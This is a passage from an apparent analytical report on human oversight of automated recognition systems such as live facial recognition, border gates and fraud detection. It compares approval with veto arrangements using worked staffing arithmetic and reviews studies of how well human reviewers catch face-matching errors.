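More recent studies have used other scales of autonomy, with mixed results. Most report a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement would be feasible in various work tasks, and their alpha was 0.51. The experts did not agree closely, though they were judging what AI could do in a job rather than how an existing system operates.

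In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two of the researchers independently rated how much each of 20 participants had delegated to AI, on a five-level scale. They chose the same level for half of the participants and differed by one level for the rest. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.65. That is reasonable for many purposes, but a near miss can be serious when the levels describe human oversight, because approval and veto are neighbouring levels.

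Much better agreement is possible. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.94 for sorting software developers' written answers by how much AI autonomy the developers would accept, also on a five-level scale. The researchers could give borderline answers in-between labels, which probably helped. The developers were also writing specifically about AI autonomy, so their answers were likely to contain the information needed to choose a level, which descriptions of deployed systems often omit.

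### Errors in incident statistics and inventories

Comparing the harm done under different kinds of oversight requires reliable labels. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, 80 with a human in the loop and 20 with a human on the loop, and annotators mislabel one in five of each kind. They will correctly label 16 of the 20 on-the-loop incidents but give the same label to 16 of the 80 in-the-loop ones. The database will show 32 on-the-loop incidents instead of 20, and half of those labels will be wrong.

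Such errors also make real differences look smaller. If serious harm occurred in 40% of the on-the-loop incidents and 10% of the in-the-loop ones, the rates in the mislabelled data would be about 25% and 12%. A fourfold difference would look twofold, even though the annotators had no bias towards either label. Collecting more incidents wouldn't fix this, because the number of errors would grow with the database.

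According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), repeated work on definitions, examples and procedures can reduce but not remove variation between annotators who use CSET's harm taxonomy, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differ.

Many incidents have no autonomy label. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that nobody has applied any of the database's taxonomies to all of its incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes autonomy as an optional judgment in that database, and found that the core fields of the OECD's incident monitor don't explicitly require such details. The OECD had planned to base its incident reporting on the classification framework.

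A single wrong label in an inventory of systems can matter, because an official may use it to decide which systems need a closer look. CSET shaded its summary table for Frameworks B and C for this purpose, with darker cells for combinations of autonomy and impact that called for more oversight. If a police force registered an on-the-loop system as low autonomy, the official would assume that someone approved every action and might not look closer. An inventory could reduce this risk by also asking the operator what the system does if nobody responds and how long it waits first.

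## At which level do recognition and monitoring systems work?

Some recognition and monitoring systems work at several levels at once, because what they do if nobody responds differs from one step to the next. A single label therefore describes only part of what they do. A police camera scans a crowd whether or not anyone is looking at the screen, but it can't stop anyone in the street. A border gate opens by itself for some travellers and leaves others to an officer.

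### Four stages of automation

In the four-stage model mentioned earlier, acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out can each have a different level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed the model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to help designers decide what to automate. A designer would first consider how automating a stage affects the people who work with the system, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

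Without software, a steward at a stadium gate carries out all four stages himself. He looks at the faces in the queue, compares them with photographs he saw that morning, decides that one man is banned, and steps in front of him. Software can take over any of these stages, and it changes the steward's work at the others. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Once a camera and a face matcher are used for the looking and comparing, the steward judges pairs of photographs instead of searching a crowd.

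The four-stage model has an entry for every step, including the early ones, which can affect far more people than later ones, but CSET's labels of action, decision and perception record only the furthest step the software completes.

### Live facial recognition, stage by stage

British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) describes the process for a railway pilot in enough detail to assign a level to each stage. An officer, normally a superintendent or above, authorises the deployment, and staff load a watchlist. From then on, the first two stages run automatically for everyone in the camera's "zone of recognition". The software immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone whose face does not trigger an alert. When a face triggers an alert, the software shows the captured and stored images to an operator or to an engagement officer, who can approach people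 on the spot.

Officers handle the other two stages. The operator assesses the alert, but the engagement officer has the final say on whether to approach the person, allowing for factors such as dim light or a change in appearance. An alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or detention. Officers should check further first, unless the person refuses to cooperate and they genuinely believe they must act sooner.

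British Transport Police call this a "human in the loop" process. Strictly, the stop is closer to human support, because the software cannot detain anyone. But officers are not entirely free to ignore an alert, since the force generally expects them to engage if their review and risk assessment support it.

Immigration officers at UK ports use a longer chain of human checks. Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), a police officer reviews each alert and refers apparent matches to an immigration officer, who reviews them again. If the immigration officer agrees, a colleague receives a description of the passenger, approaches them, establishes their identity, nationality and status, and decides what to do. The first two officers can prevent an unjustified approach and the third can end one quickly, but none can prevent the scan because it happens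 before they are involved.

The port procedure also lets a director veto a whole deployment, and the authorising official should notify the director seven days ahead. A veto would prevent every passenger from being scanned, whereas an officer who rejects an alert prevents one passenger from being approached.

Computer Weekly reported that the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, planned to mount cameras on street furniture in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, with officers monitoring them remotely. The levels would stay the same, because the software would still scan everyone and officers would still decide whom to stop.

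### Scanned or stopped

British Transport Police promise that "there will always be a human being making the decision to engage". That is true of stopping someone, but no human decides whether to scan a particular passer-by.

On 23 April 2026, cameras outside Tottenham Court Road station scanned an estimated 55,970 faces in six and a half hours, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). That is more than two faces a second. Comparing each face once with all 17,905 watchlist entries would take about a billion comparisons. The system raised 14 alerts, so officers had one match to judge for roughly every 4,000 faces. In Shoreditch on 21 August, the system scanned an estimated 2,953 faces in more than three hours and raised no alerts, so officers had no matches to judge.

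A stop singles out one person, takes up their time and may end in an arrest, whereas a scan lasts a moment and the person may not notice it despite the signs. British Transport Police still tell authorising officers to assume that the right to a private life is relevant to both, and to putting someone on a watchlist. Of the three, only the stop depends on an officer's judgement of a match.

In April 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), found that any intrusion on the two claimants "is not directed at them", since the police have no interest in their biometrics unless the system makes an error (quoted in Twickenham Nub News, *Met police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*). This is a good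 reason to regard a scan as less serious than a stop, but it also confirms that nobody chose these people for scanning.

Requiring an officer to approve each scan would probably make scanning more intrusive, because the officer would have to look at every face and the system would have to keep each one until the officer responded, instead of comparing and deleting it automatically. Human control therefore has to come before the scan, in decisions that cover many people at once. At British Transport Police, the authorising officer must consider whether a less intrusive method, such as door-to-door enquiries, would work, and whether fewer cameras or a shorter deployment would be enough.

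Each such decision covers many people. According to Twickenham Nub News, the claimants' barrister told the court that the Metropolitan Police had used the technology 231 times in 2025 and scanned around four million faces, while the force's commissioner spoke of more than three million. That is an average of roughly 13,000 to 17,000 faces per use.

Passers-by also have some control. Neither railway police nor immigration officers can compel anyone to walk through the zone, and the Home Office reminds its officers that avoiding it is not sufficient grounds for further inquiry. This helps only people who notice the signs in time and have another route.

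### Searches, gates, behaviour and fraud

In a retrospective search, a person chooses whose image to search for. The Metropolitan Police take images from CCTV, mobile phones or members of the public and search for them in part of the force's custody image database. Software compares the images automatically, and a person always reviews a match. For the people in the database, though, the search is much like a live scan, because the software can compare their faces with the new image without anyone deciding to check them in particular. Unlike people approaching a live scan, they have no sign to warn them and cannot avoid the search by taking another route.

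The same force has begun a trial of operator-initiated facial recognition, in which a small number of trained officers can use the software to help identify a particular person. An officer decides whether to run each scan and what to do afterwards. The three police uses of face matching therefore differ at the first stage, but all leave the final decision to an officer.

An automated border gate typically compares a traveller's face with the photograph stored in their passport's chip and checks the passport against official records. If both checks pass, the gate opens, while one officer at a console supervises several lanes and can intervene. This is human-on-the-loop, because the traveller goes through unless the officer prevents it. If the face does not match closely enough, the software keeps the gate shut without anyone's approval, and the traveller goes to a desk where an officer decides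 whether they may enter the country.

A strong match on the police camera brings an officer over to a passer-by, whereas a strong match at the gate lets a traveller through. A genuine traveller whom the gate wrongly rejects will therefore see a human reviewer after a delay. An impostor whom it wrongly accepts gets only as much attention as the supervising officer can spare, which is four seconds per traveller if the officer watches five lanes and each handles a traveller every 20 seconds. The officer's veto here mainly protects the border, and travellers benefit more from the human review at the desk.

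Video analysis that flags behaviour such as a fall, a fight or someone lingering near a cash machine usually automates the first two stages and leaves the response to control room staff. Five hundred cameras record 12,000 hours of video a day. If the software produces 50 alerts, each with a 30-second clip, staff see 25 minutes of that video. Without the software they would also miss most events, because nobody can watch 500 screens, so it may well increase the number they notice. But its developers and the operator decide in advance which behaviour counts as suspicious. The operator can also connect different alerts to different actions. An alert about a possible fall might wait for an employee to send help, while one about a possible intruder immediately triggers a recorded warning.

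Fraud detection can automate all four stages, as in the earlier example of the account frozen at night. The level of automation can also vary with the score. A bank might freeze an account at the highest scores, let payments through at the lowest, and text the customer to confirm a payment at scores in between, which makes the customer the human in the loop.

The table shows a typical arrangement for each system. Individual installations can differ.

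| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing what to do | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Automatic, for everyone in view | Automatic, up to the alert | An officer decides whether to stop the person | An officer makes the stop |
| Retrospective search | An investigator supplies the image; the database already exists | Automatic | A reviewer decides whether the faces match, and investigators decide what follows | Investigators act |
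| Border gate, face accepted | Automatic once the traveller presents a passport | Automatic | The software opens the gate unless an officer vetoes | The gate opens |
| Border gate, face rejected | Automatic once the traveller presents a passport | Automatic | The software keeps the gate shut; an officer decides on entry | An officer admits or refuses the traveller |
| Behaviour detection | Automatic, for everyone in view | Automatic, up to the alert | Control room staff decide, unless the operator has linked the alert to an action | A guard responds, or the system does |
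| Fraud detection with automatic freezing | Automatic, for every payment | Automatic | The software decides | The software freezes the account; staff can reverse it later |

### Who sets the threshold and the watchlist

A label such as "human-in-the-loop" refers to the person who sees the alert, but other people have already decided which alerts that person will see. At UK ports, the authorising officer approves the watchlist criteria and confirms that the threshold is above 0.64. According to the Home Office, the National Physical Laboratory, which tested the technology for the police, detected no bias at 0.64. Staff must also consider whether a particular stored image needs a different threshold to keep false alerts within one per 1,000 people.

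At British Transport Police, the head of intelligence or a deputy must approve each watchlist, which staff compile no more than 24 hours before the deployment. This one approval covers everyone on the list. A mistake in the list can go undetected in the later check, because an officer comparing two photographs may notice that they show different people but would have to check the records to learn that a warrant has been withdrawn.

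A longer list makes false alerts more likely for people who aren't on it. British Transport Police expect several hundred to a few thousand entries, compared with nearly 18,000 at Tottenham Court Road. With the same threshold and images of similar quality, a passer-by is about six times as likely to trigger a false alert with a list of 18,000 as with a list of 3,000.

The railway policy says the false alert rate depends greatly on how many people the system processes and less on the size of the watchlist. This is hard to reconcile with the policy's own definition of the rate as a proportion of the people processed. A bigger crowd produces more false alerts, but it raises the rate only if crowding makes faces harder to capture or match. The policy still recommends keeping the list as small as the operation allows, partly because a long list could generate more alerts than the officers can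 handle. The number of officers on duty therefore has some influence on whom the system looks for.

### The people no reviewer sees

Some faces never reach a reviewer. Some images are too poor to compare. When the software has too many faces to process, it may skip frames to catch up. Other faces are compared but score below the threshold. In each case, no alert appears and the person walks on.

That result takes effect without human involvement. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales, presents the software as an aid to staff, "rather than the identification process being conducted solely by an algorithm" (*Live facial recognition*).

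That is accurate when the software flags someone, but when it doesn't, no human checks whether the person is on the list. Live facial recognition is therefore human-out-of-the-loop for everyone who doesn't trigger an alert, just as DBS's filter was for the money-laundering alerts it dismissed.

The Home Office's public guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, promises that biometric data will be deleted immediately for "anyone not on the watchlist". In practice, the software can only delete the data of people it doesn't match, including wanted people it has missed. If it wrongly flags an innocent person, British Transport Police may normally keep that person's data for up to 24 hours after the deployment.

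Officers can correct a false alert because they see it. British Transport Police calculate the false alert rate before and after the operator dismisses the alerts that look wrong, and the difference shows how many errors the operator caught. They cannot make this comparison for missed matches, because a miss produces no alert to dismiss or confirm. Immediate deletion protects everyone else's privacy, but it also removes the templates that might have revealed the miss. The ordinary camera footage can be kept for up to 31 days, but the routine review after a deployment concentrates on the alerts.

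To estimate how many people the system misses, the force puts volunteers from its own staff on a test watchlist and has them walk past the camera. If 20 volunteers each pass five times and the system raises 85 correct alerts, it has recognised them 85% of the time. The rate for wanted people may well be lower, since their custody photographs may be old and some will try to hide their faces.

Missed cases are easier to discover in some of the other systems. After a retrospective search, investigators may still have the image and the database, so they can search again with better software. A bank often learns of missed fraud when a customer complains about a payment they didn't make. Money laundering rarely produces such a complaint, because the account holder may be the launderer.

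## What changes when approval becomes a veto?

When alerts arrive faster than reviewers can check them, the choice between approval and veto determines what happens to the rest.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare an approval requirement to a gate and a veto to a switch that can redirect a process already running. They object that the ten-level scale treats the step from approval (level 5) to veto (level 6) as one more increment, even though it changes the kind of causal role the person has.

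### Counting wrong actions

Let *F* be the number of false alerts in a day, *c* the share of alerts that reviewers check in time, and *d* the share of the false alerts they check that they catch. Under approval, a false alert leads to a wrong action only if a reviewer checks it and misses the mistake:

wrong actions under approval = F · c · (1 − d)

Under a veto, it leads to a wrong action unless a reviewer checks it and catches the mistake:

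wrong actions under veto = F · (1 − c · d)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves F · (1 − c), which is the number of false alerts nobody checked. The detection rate *d* drops out because reviewers catch the same mistakes among the alerts they check, whether their job is to approve or to veto.

Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts a day, of which 100 are false. Two reviewers each work ten hours and spend two minutes on each alert, so they check 600 and *c* is 0.6. Measured catch rates vary widely, but suppose the reviewers catch 70% of the false alerts they check and never reject a correct one. If they check alerts in the order they arrive, about 60 of the 600 will be false. They will catch 42 of these and miss 18.

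Under approval, those 18 are the only wrong actions, but the 360 correct alerts among the 400 unchecked ones have no effect. Under a veto, all 360 take effect, but so do the 40 unchecked false alerts, which brings the wrong actions to 58. If the reviewers had time to check every alert, both arrangements would produce 30 wrong actions, and every correct alert would take effect.

### Staffing and the veto window

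Hiring more reviewers has opposite effects on the number of wrong actions under the two arrangements.

| Reviewers | Share of alerts checked | Wrong actions under approval | Correct alerts without effect under approval | Wrong actions under veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| 1 | 30% | 9 | 630 | 79 |
| 2 | 60% | 18 | 360 | 58 |
| 3 | 90% | 27 | 90 | 37 |
| 4 | 100% | 30 | 0 | 30 |

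Under approval, the number of wrong actions rises with more reviewers because the system takes more actions overall. The share of actions that are wrong stays at about 3%, since every action has passed the same check. Under a veto, that share falls from 10% with no reviewers to about 3% with four.

The two arrangements also differ in who is harmed by understaffing. If a manager cuts the team from four to two under approval, 360 correct alerts a day have no effect, and the operator has a strong reason to notice. Under a veto, the system still acts on every correct alert and there is no backlog, but it takes 28 more wrong actions a day, which affect people outside the organisation. An operator under pressure to save money may therefore find a veto easier to understaff.

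The table assumes that reviewers can check an alert at any time during the day. With a veto, they have to finish checking it before the veto window closes. Suppose the 1,000 alerts arrive in batches of ten, one batch every six minutes over the ten-hour day. Two reviewers can check two alerts from each batch in the first two minutes, four in four minutes and six in six minutes.

| Veto window | Wrong actions with two reviewers | Wrong actions with four reviewers |
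|---|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes | 100 | 100 |
| 2 minutes | 86 | 72 |
| 4 minutes | 72 | 44 |
| 6 minutes | 58 | 30 |

Four reviewers with a two-minute window let through more wrong actions than two reviewers with a six-minute window. The four reviewers are idle for four minutes out of every six because the actions they haven't reviewed have already taken effect. Extending the window beyond six minutes doesn't help the two reviewers, who are already busy all day. An operator who wants fewer wrong actions therefore needs to know whether the window is too short or there are too few reviewers.

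A reviewer can be on the loop even when the window for intervening is long. Baum and Laux give the example of decisions that an organisation holds back and releases in batches after a review. Their criterion is whether a person can intervene before a decision takes effect. A weekly audit of decisions already in force can improve the system's later behaviour, but it doesn't increase *c*.

### Acting on an alert nobody has checked

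Since the arrangements differ only in what happens to unchecked alerts, choosing between them means deciding whether to act on an alert that nobody has looked at. Let *T* be the number of correct alerts, *h* the harm done by a wrong action, and *b* the harm prevented by a correct one. Switching from approval to veto adds F · (1 − c) wrong actions and T · (1 − c) correct ones, so it does more good than harm if

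T · b > F · h

Neither *c* nor *d* appears in this condition. Better staffing makes the choice matter less but doesn't change which arrangement is better. In the example there are nine correct alerts for every false one, so a veto is better unless a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents. At the stadium, on a day when only two banned supporters come, acting on unchecked alerts would turn away about six innocent people for every banned one.

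In Queensland, Australia, road cameras photograph drivers, and software checks the images for people using a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and passed 2.7 million to human reviewers, and the state issued about 114,000 fines. Only about one in 24 of the cases passed to reviewers led to a fine.

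If the state had instead sent a fine for every alert unless a reviewer cancelled it, and reviewers had missed 1% of the alerts, 27,000 fines would have gone out unchecked. If the same share of these alerts deserved fines as under the existing process, almost 26,000 of the fines would have gone to drivers whom that process did not fine. Some of these drivers may have committed an offence that officials couldn't prove, but fining them would still have been wrong.

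The harm *h* depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. In its 2021 notes for the OECD, CSET called reversibility "intuitive for policymakers", but it is easy to overestimate how reversible an action is. A steward can unlock the stadium gate, but if the man waits until the final whistle, he has missed the match. A bank can unfreeze an account, though perhaps not before its owner has missed a rent payment. The person must also learn what happened and complain to someone who can reverse it.

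The harm from failing to act can be just as permanent. If a bank waits for approval while a thief empties an account, it may never recover the money. Reversibility is a reason to prefer a veto only when a mistaken action is easier to undo than the harm it is meant to prevent.

YouTube faced this choice in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home. Its software normally sent suspicious videos to people, who cleared millions of them every quarter. YouTube could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could check, or let the software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, as it explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). It chose the second, knowing that the software would remove some videos that broke no rules. These removals were human-out-of-the-loop, with an appeal afterwards, so they show what can happen when *c* falls to zero.

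YouTube removed 11.4 million videos that quarter, more than double the previous quarter's total, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and videos restored on appeal rose from about 41,000 to 161,000.

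Creators appealed against fewer than 3% of removals, and half of those appeals succeeded. YouTube restored only 1.4% of the videos it removed, but it probably made many more mistakes than it corrected, because so few removals were appealed. The error rate among all removals was probably below half, because creators with a good case have more reason to appeal.

YouTube let its software remove videos without human review, but a strike, which is a penalty against a creator's account, usually still needed a person. YouTube issued strikes without review only when it had very high confidence that the video broke the rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar division by stakes, with approval reserved for decisions above a certain value or affecting vulnerable people.

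### When reviewers hurry

The model treats *c* and *d* as independent, but reviewers with too many alerts may speed up instead of leaving some unchecked. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) divides the time reviewers have by the time they would need to check everything properly. When this ratio falls below one, either some items go unchecked or each gets less attention, and more mistakes get through.

The two reviewers in the example could check all 1,000 alerts if they spent 72 seconds on each. Suppose they then caught only 30% of false alerts instead of 70%. Approval and veto would both produce 70 wrong actions. Under approval, that is almost four times as many as before, although the 360 correct alerts that previously went unreviewed would now take effect. Under a veto, working faster reduces wrong actions only if the reviewers still catch more than 42% of false alerts, the share they stopped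 at their normal pace (0.6 × 0.7).

Naito cites evidence that something like this happens in patent offices. After promotions that gave examiners less time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. But examining a patent is very different from comparing two faces, and Naito's own model is theoretical, with no measured values for review capacity.

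Naito also shows why hiring may offer only temporary relief. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity means reviewers fall behind only 2.6 years later than they otherwise would. The argument is about institutions such as patent offices and courts, which can't control how much people submit. A camera operator has more control, since it can raise the threshold, shorten the watchlist or switch off cameras.

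An approver who presses "confirm" every time lets all 100 false alerts through, while the careful reviewers with a veto let through 58. This supports Baum and Laux's argument that a well-run veto can protect people better than rubber-stamp approval. But it compares careful reviewers with a careless one. If reviewers check the same alerts equally well, approval never produces more wrong actions than a veto.

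The order in which reviewers check alerts also matters. If similarity scores help to separate correct alerts from false ones, reviewers with a veto should start with the weakest matches, because the strong ones can take effect without them. Suppose the weakest 600 alerts contain 90 of the 100 false ones. Checking those 600 first would reduce wrong actions from 58 to 37, the same reduction as adding a third reviewer. Under approval, the same order would waste much of the reviewers' time on alerts they should reject and leave 390 correct alerts without effect, so approvers should usually start with the strongest matches.

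In practice, reviewers will also reject some correct alerts. If they rejected 5% of the correct alerts they checked, 27 more correct alerts would have no effect under either arrangement, so the difference between the two arrangements would stay the same.

### Which purposes of the human role survive

People want a human involved for reasons other than reducing mistakes. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person may play in an automated decision:

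- correcting errors, including bias and decisions that don't suit the circumstances
- providing resilience, by taking over or stopping the system when it fails
- giving reasons
- protecting the dignity of the people affected
- bearing responsibility
- standing in as proof that someone has done something about the risks
- adding friction, which slows the process
- keeping a job that software might otherwise take
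- acting as an interface between the system and its users

They urge lawmakers to say which role the person is meant to fill, because each requires different powers. Under either arrangement, a person can keep a job or serve as proof of action just by being there. The veto suits the resilience role, which requires someone who can intervene when a system is running by itself. The other roles depend more on what happens to the 400 alerts a day that nobody checks. In the example, the system acts on all of these under the veto, where they make up 42% of its 958 actions, and on none of them under approval.

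To correct errors, a reviewer must be able to change the system's result, and both approval and veto allow this for the alerts the reviewer checks. Some corrections require knowledge that the software lacks. For example, the stadium's system might correctly recognise a banned supporter who is trying to escape a crush outside the gate. A reviewer who saw this would let him in. If nobody looks, the gate stays open to him under approval but locks under a veto.

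**Giving reasons.** To explain a decision, a person needs to understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. A person could therefore still fill this role without approval power or even a veto. But in the example, nobody considered the case at the time for 42% of the actions. An employee could look up the match afterwards and explain it, though Crootof and colleagues warn that an explanation from someone who doesn't understand the system's basis is little more than a rationalisation. An approver who barely looked at the photographs would have the same difficulty.

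Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the argument that human involvement respects people's dignity. In the strong version, having a person make the decision itself shows respect, so a veto fails everyone whose alert no one checked, even if the match was correct. In the weak version, the person matters because of what they do, such as listening to someone's circumstances. A prompt appeal to an employee who can reverse the decision might then be enough, even though the software acted first.

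**Bearing responsibility.** It can be fair to hold a person responsible for a decision if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Someone who lacked these may still be blamed, becoming what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge". A veto makes this more likely. The system can record who agreed to what when an approver presses "confirm", but a reviewer with a veto may let an alert through without leaving any record. An investigator then can't tell whether the reviewer examined the alert or never opened it.

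Baum and Laux note that a reviewer who watches and deliberately does nothing has no causal effect on that decision, although they would have stopped a faulty one. A log of which alerts the reviewer opened would provide evidence of this vigilance. In the example, it would also show that only 18 of the 58 wrong actions came from alerts the reviewers had checked. Whoever set the staffing and the veto window is responsible for the other 40, which came from alerts the reviewers had no time to check.

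Crootof and colleagues suggest that requiring a person to take part in each use of facial recognition could limit the speed and capacity of police surveillance. Approval has this effect because the system can't act on more alerts than people can check. A veto window delays each action but doesn't limit how many the system takes. If the operator doubled the number of cameras and alerts without hiring anyone, the two reviewers would still approve about 558 actions a day, while the veto system would carry out about 1,960.

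According to Baum and Laux, having to approve every decision makes a person part of the process, which can make it harder for them to judge that process critically. They suggest adding a separate person to look for patterns across many decisions. This person can supplement either approval or a veto, but can't protect an individual from a wrong action that has already taken effect.

### When delay does the harm

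A veto is most clearly better than approval when waiting for approval would defeat the system's purpose. According to Apple, its watches issue an alert when they detect a severe car crash. If the wearer neither calls for help nor cancels the alert within ten seconds, the watch begins a 30-second countdown, sounding an alarm and tapping the wearer's wrist. It then calls the emergency services and gives them the location. If the watch required approval, it would not make the call for an unconscious driver, who needs it most.

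In this case, silence is evidence that the system should act, because injured people are less likely to respond. That evidence is weaker when uninjured people can easily miss the warning. The Colorado Sun (2022) reported that emergency dispatchers in one ski county received 71 automatic crash calls from skiers' phones and watches in one weekend, and none involved an emergency. When a skier didn't answer a return call, a deputy asked the ski patrol to check the location. Dispatchers, deputies and patrollers therefore did the extra work when skiers didn't use their veto. The figure excludes skiers who cancelled in time, so it doesn't measure how often the veto worked.

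Silence was much poorer evidence in Michigan. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a state system that flagged people for unemployment benefit fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them didn't check. If they didn't respond, the system charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these charges were wrong.

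With a human reviewer, 44% of fraud findings were wrong. If the reviewers had started with the same mix of cases as the group without review and kept every correct finding, they would have had to catch about 94% of the false accusations to reach that rate. More likely, the two groups of cases differed. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding.

Sometimes even a veto is too slow. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes in an emergency before anyone could react. A person can still adjust in advance how readily it brakes, much as an operator sets the threshold for a face match.

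Fire alarms offer a way to handle an absent reviewer. Electrical Contractor's *Purposefully delayed fire alarm notification* describes a "positive alarm sequence" that some buildings use. When a detector goes off, someone must acknowledge the signal at the control panel within 15 seconds, or the alarm sounds throughout the building. If they do, trained staff have 180 seconds to investigate and reset the system before the alarm sounds anyway. An empty control room therefore delays the evacuation by only 15 seconds.

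A bank could use the same acknowledgement step with the opposite default. If an employee responded within 15 seconds, the software would freeze the account unless the employee cancelled, and if nobody responded, it would wait for approval. A thief who learned when the fraud desk was empty could exploit this. To reduce that risk, the software could hold only the suspicious payment overnight, which is easier to undo than a freeze. An employee could then decide about the account in the morning.

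## How well do people catch a recognition system's mistakes?

A reviewer who has time to check an alert may still misjudge it. In experiments, the share of mismatched faces that people notice has ranged from about half to more than 90%. The share depends on how alike the faces are, how often mismatches occur and what result the software has already shown the reviewer.

### Judging faces one at a time

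People who review face matches nearly always compare photographs of strangers. Most people easily recognise faces they know, but they are much worse at judging whether two photographs of a stranger show the same person. Average accuracy on tests with unfamiliar faces is often only 70 to 80%, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024).

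Years in the job don't necessarily help. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs on ID cards and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested a task that Australian passport staff do every day. Software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight most similar to an applicant's. In half of these lists, the researchers replaced one lookalike with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide that none of the eight matched. The 24 passport staff who routinely reviewed such lists were right 48.1% of the time, and 48 untrained people were right 47.6% of the time. Seven specialist examiners, who spent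 much of their working day on detailed comparisons, were right 69.1% of the time. Individual passport officers scored from 20% to 85%, and length of service made no difference.

The lists were difficult because many of the applicants were children or adolescents and the photographs were taken years apart. The software is also out of date. On good images, current algorithms can miss fewer than 1% of true matches while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs of different people. But the researchers put the applicants into the lists themselves, so the errors they measured were human, and better software would not have removed them.

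A system's verdict can also change a reviewer's judgement. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers 12 pairs of faces to compare. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another person. Each pair carried the "same" label for half of these volunteers and the "different" label for the other half. Volunteers wrongly judged 19% of the mismatched pairs to be the same person without a label, 25% with a "same" label and 17% with a "different" label. The supposed source of the label made no difference, although volunteers distrusted other people more than computers.

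Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out why. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and *W* the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly call "same". The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(W)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(W)]

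The labels did not significantly change sensitivity, which measures how well people tell pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people. The criterion, which measures how much resemblance people require before saying "same", was 0.05 with a "same" label and 0.27 with a "different" one. Volunteers therefore needed less resemblance to accept a match when the label had already declared one. A reviewer of face-match alerts always works with a "same" label, because the alert itself reports a match.

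The verdicts in that experiment were right only half the time, but more recent experiments have used systems that are usually right. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They said whether the faces matched, then saw a simulated system's verdict and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing the verdicts raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better by accepting every verdict.

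But on the six pairs the system got wrong, its verdict made people less accurate. The share of correct answers fell by about 31% for pairs shown for ten seconds and by about 45% for pairs shown for two or five seconds. The difference between the time limits was not statistically significant, and each limit had only two such pairs. People who had guessed at first adopted the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for people who had felt certain.

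Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found much the same with 94 people and a real algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. When the algorithm was wrong, people did worse than they did without advice. It made no significant difference to how often people caught its errors whether the researchers described the algorithm as 95% accurate, described it as 70% accurate or gave no accuracy figure.

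Reviewers are there to catch the system's errors. If they accepted every decision an accurate system made, their average score would rise, but they would catch none of its errors.

People and software combine better when neither sees the other's answer first. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 20 difficult pairs of face images to professional examiners, students, other groups and four algorithms. They measured accuracy as the chance that a same-person pair receives a higher rating than a different-person pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The median was 0.68 for students and 0.93 for examiners, while the best algorithm, from 2017, scored 0.96. Averaging that algorithm's ratings with one examiner's gave a median of 1.0, which was better than averaging two examiners' ratings.

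Averaging helps because people and algorithms tend to make different mistakes. Algorithms have improved since 2017, so an examiner now has fewer errors to correct. Averaging also requires a person to judge each pair before seeing the algorithm's result, but a reviewer of alerts sees only pairs that the software has already matched.

### Why a false match is a hard case

False matches are hard for people to catch. The software raises an alert when two faces produce similar templates, so the strangers it confuses usually look alike to people too. White and colleagues suggest that searching a very large database makes this worse, because a larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike.

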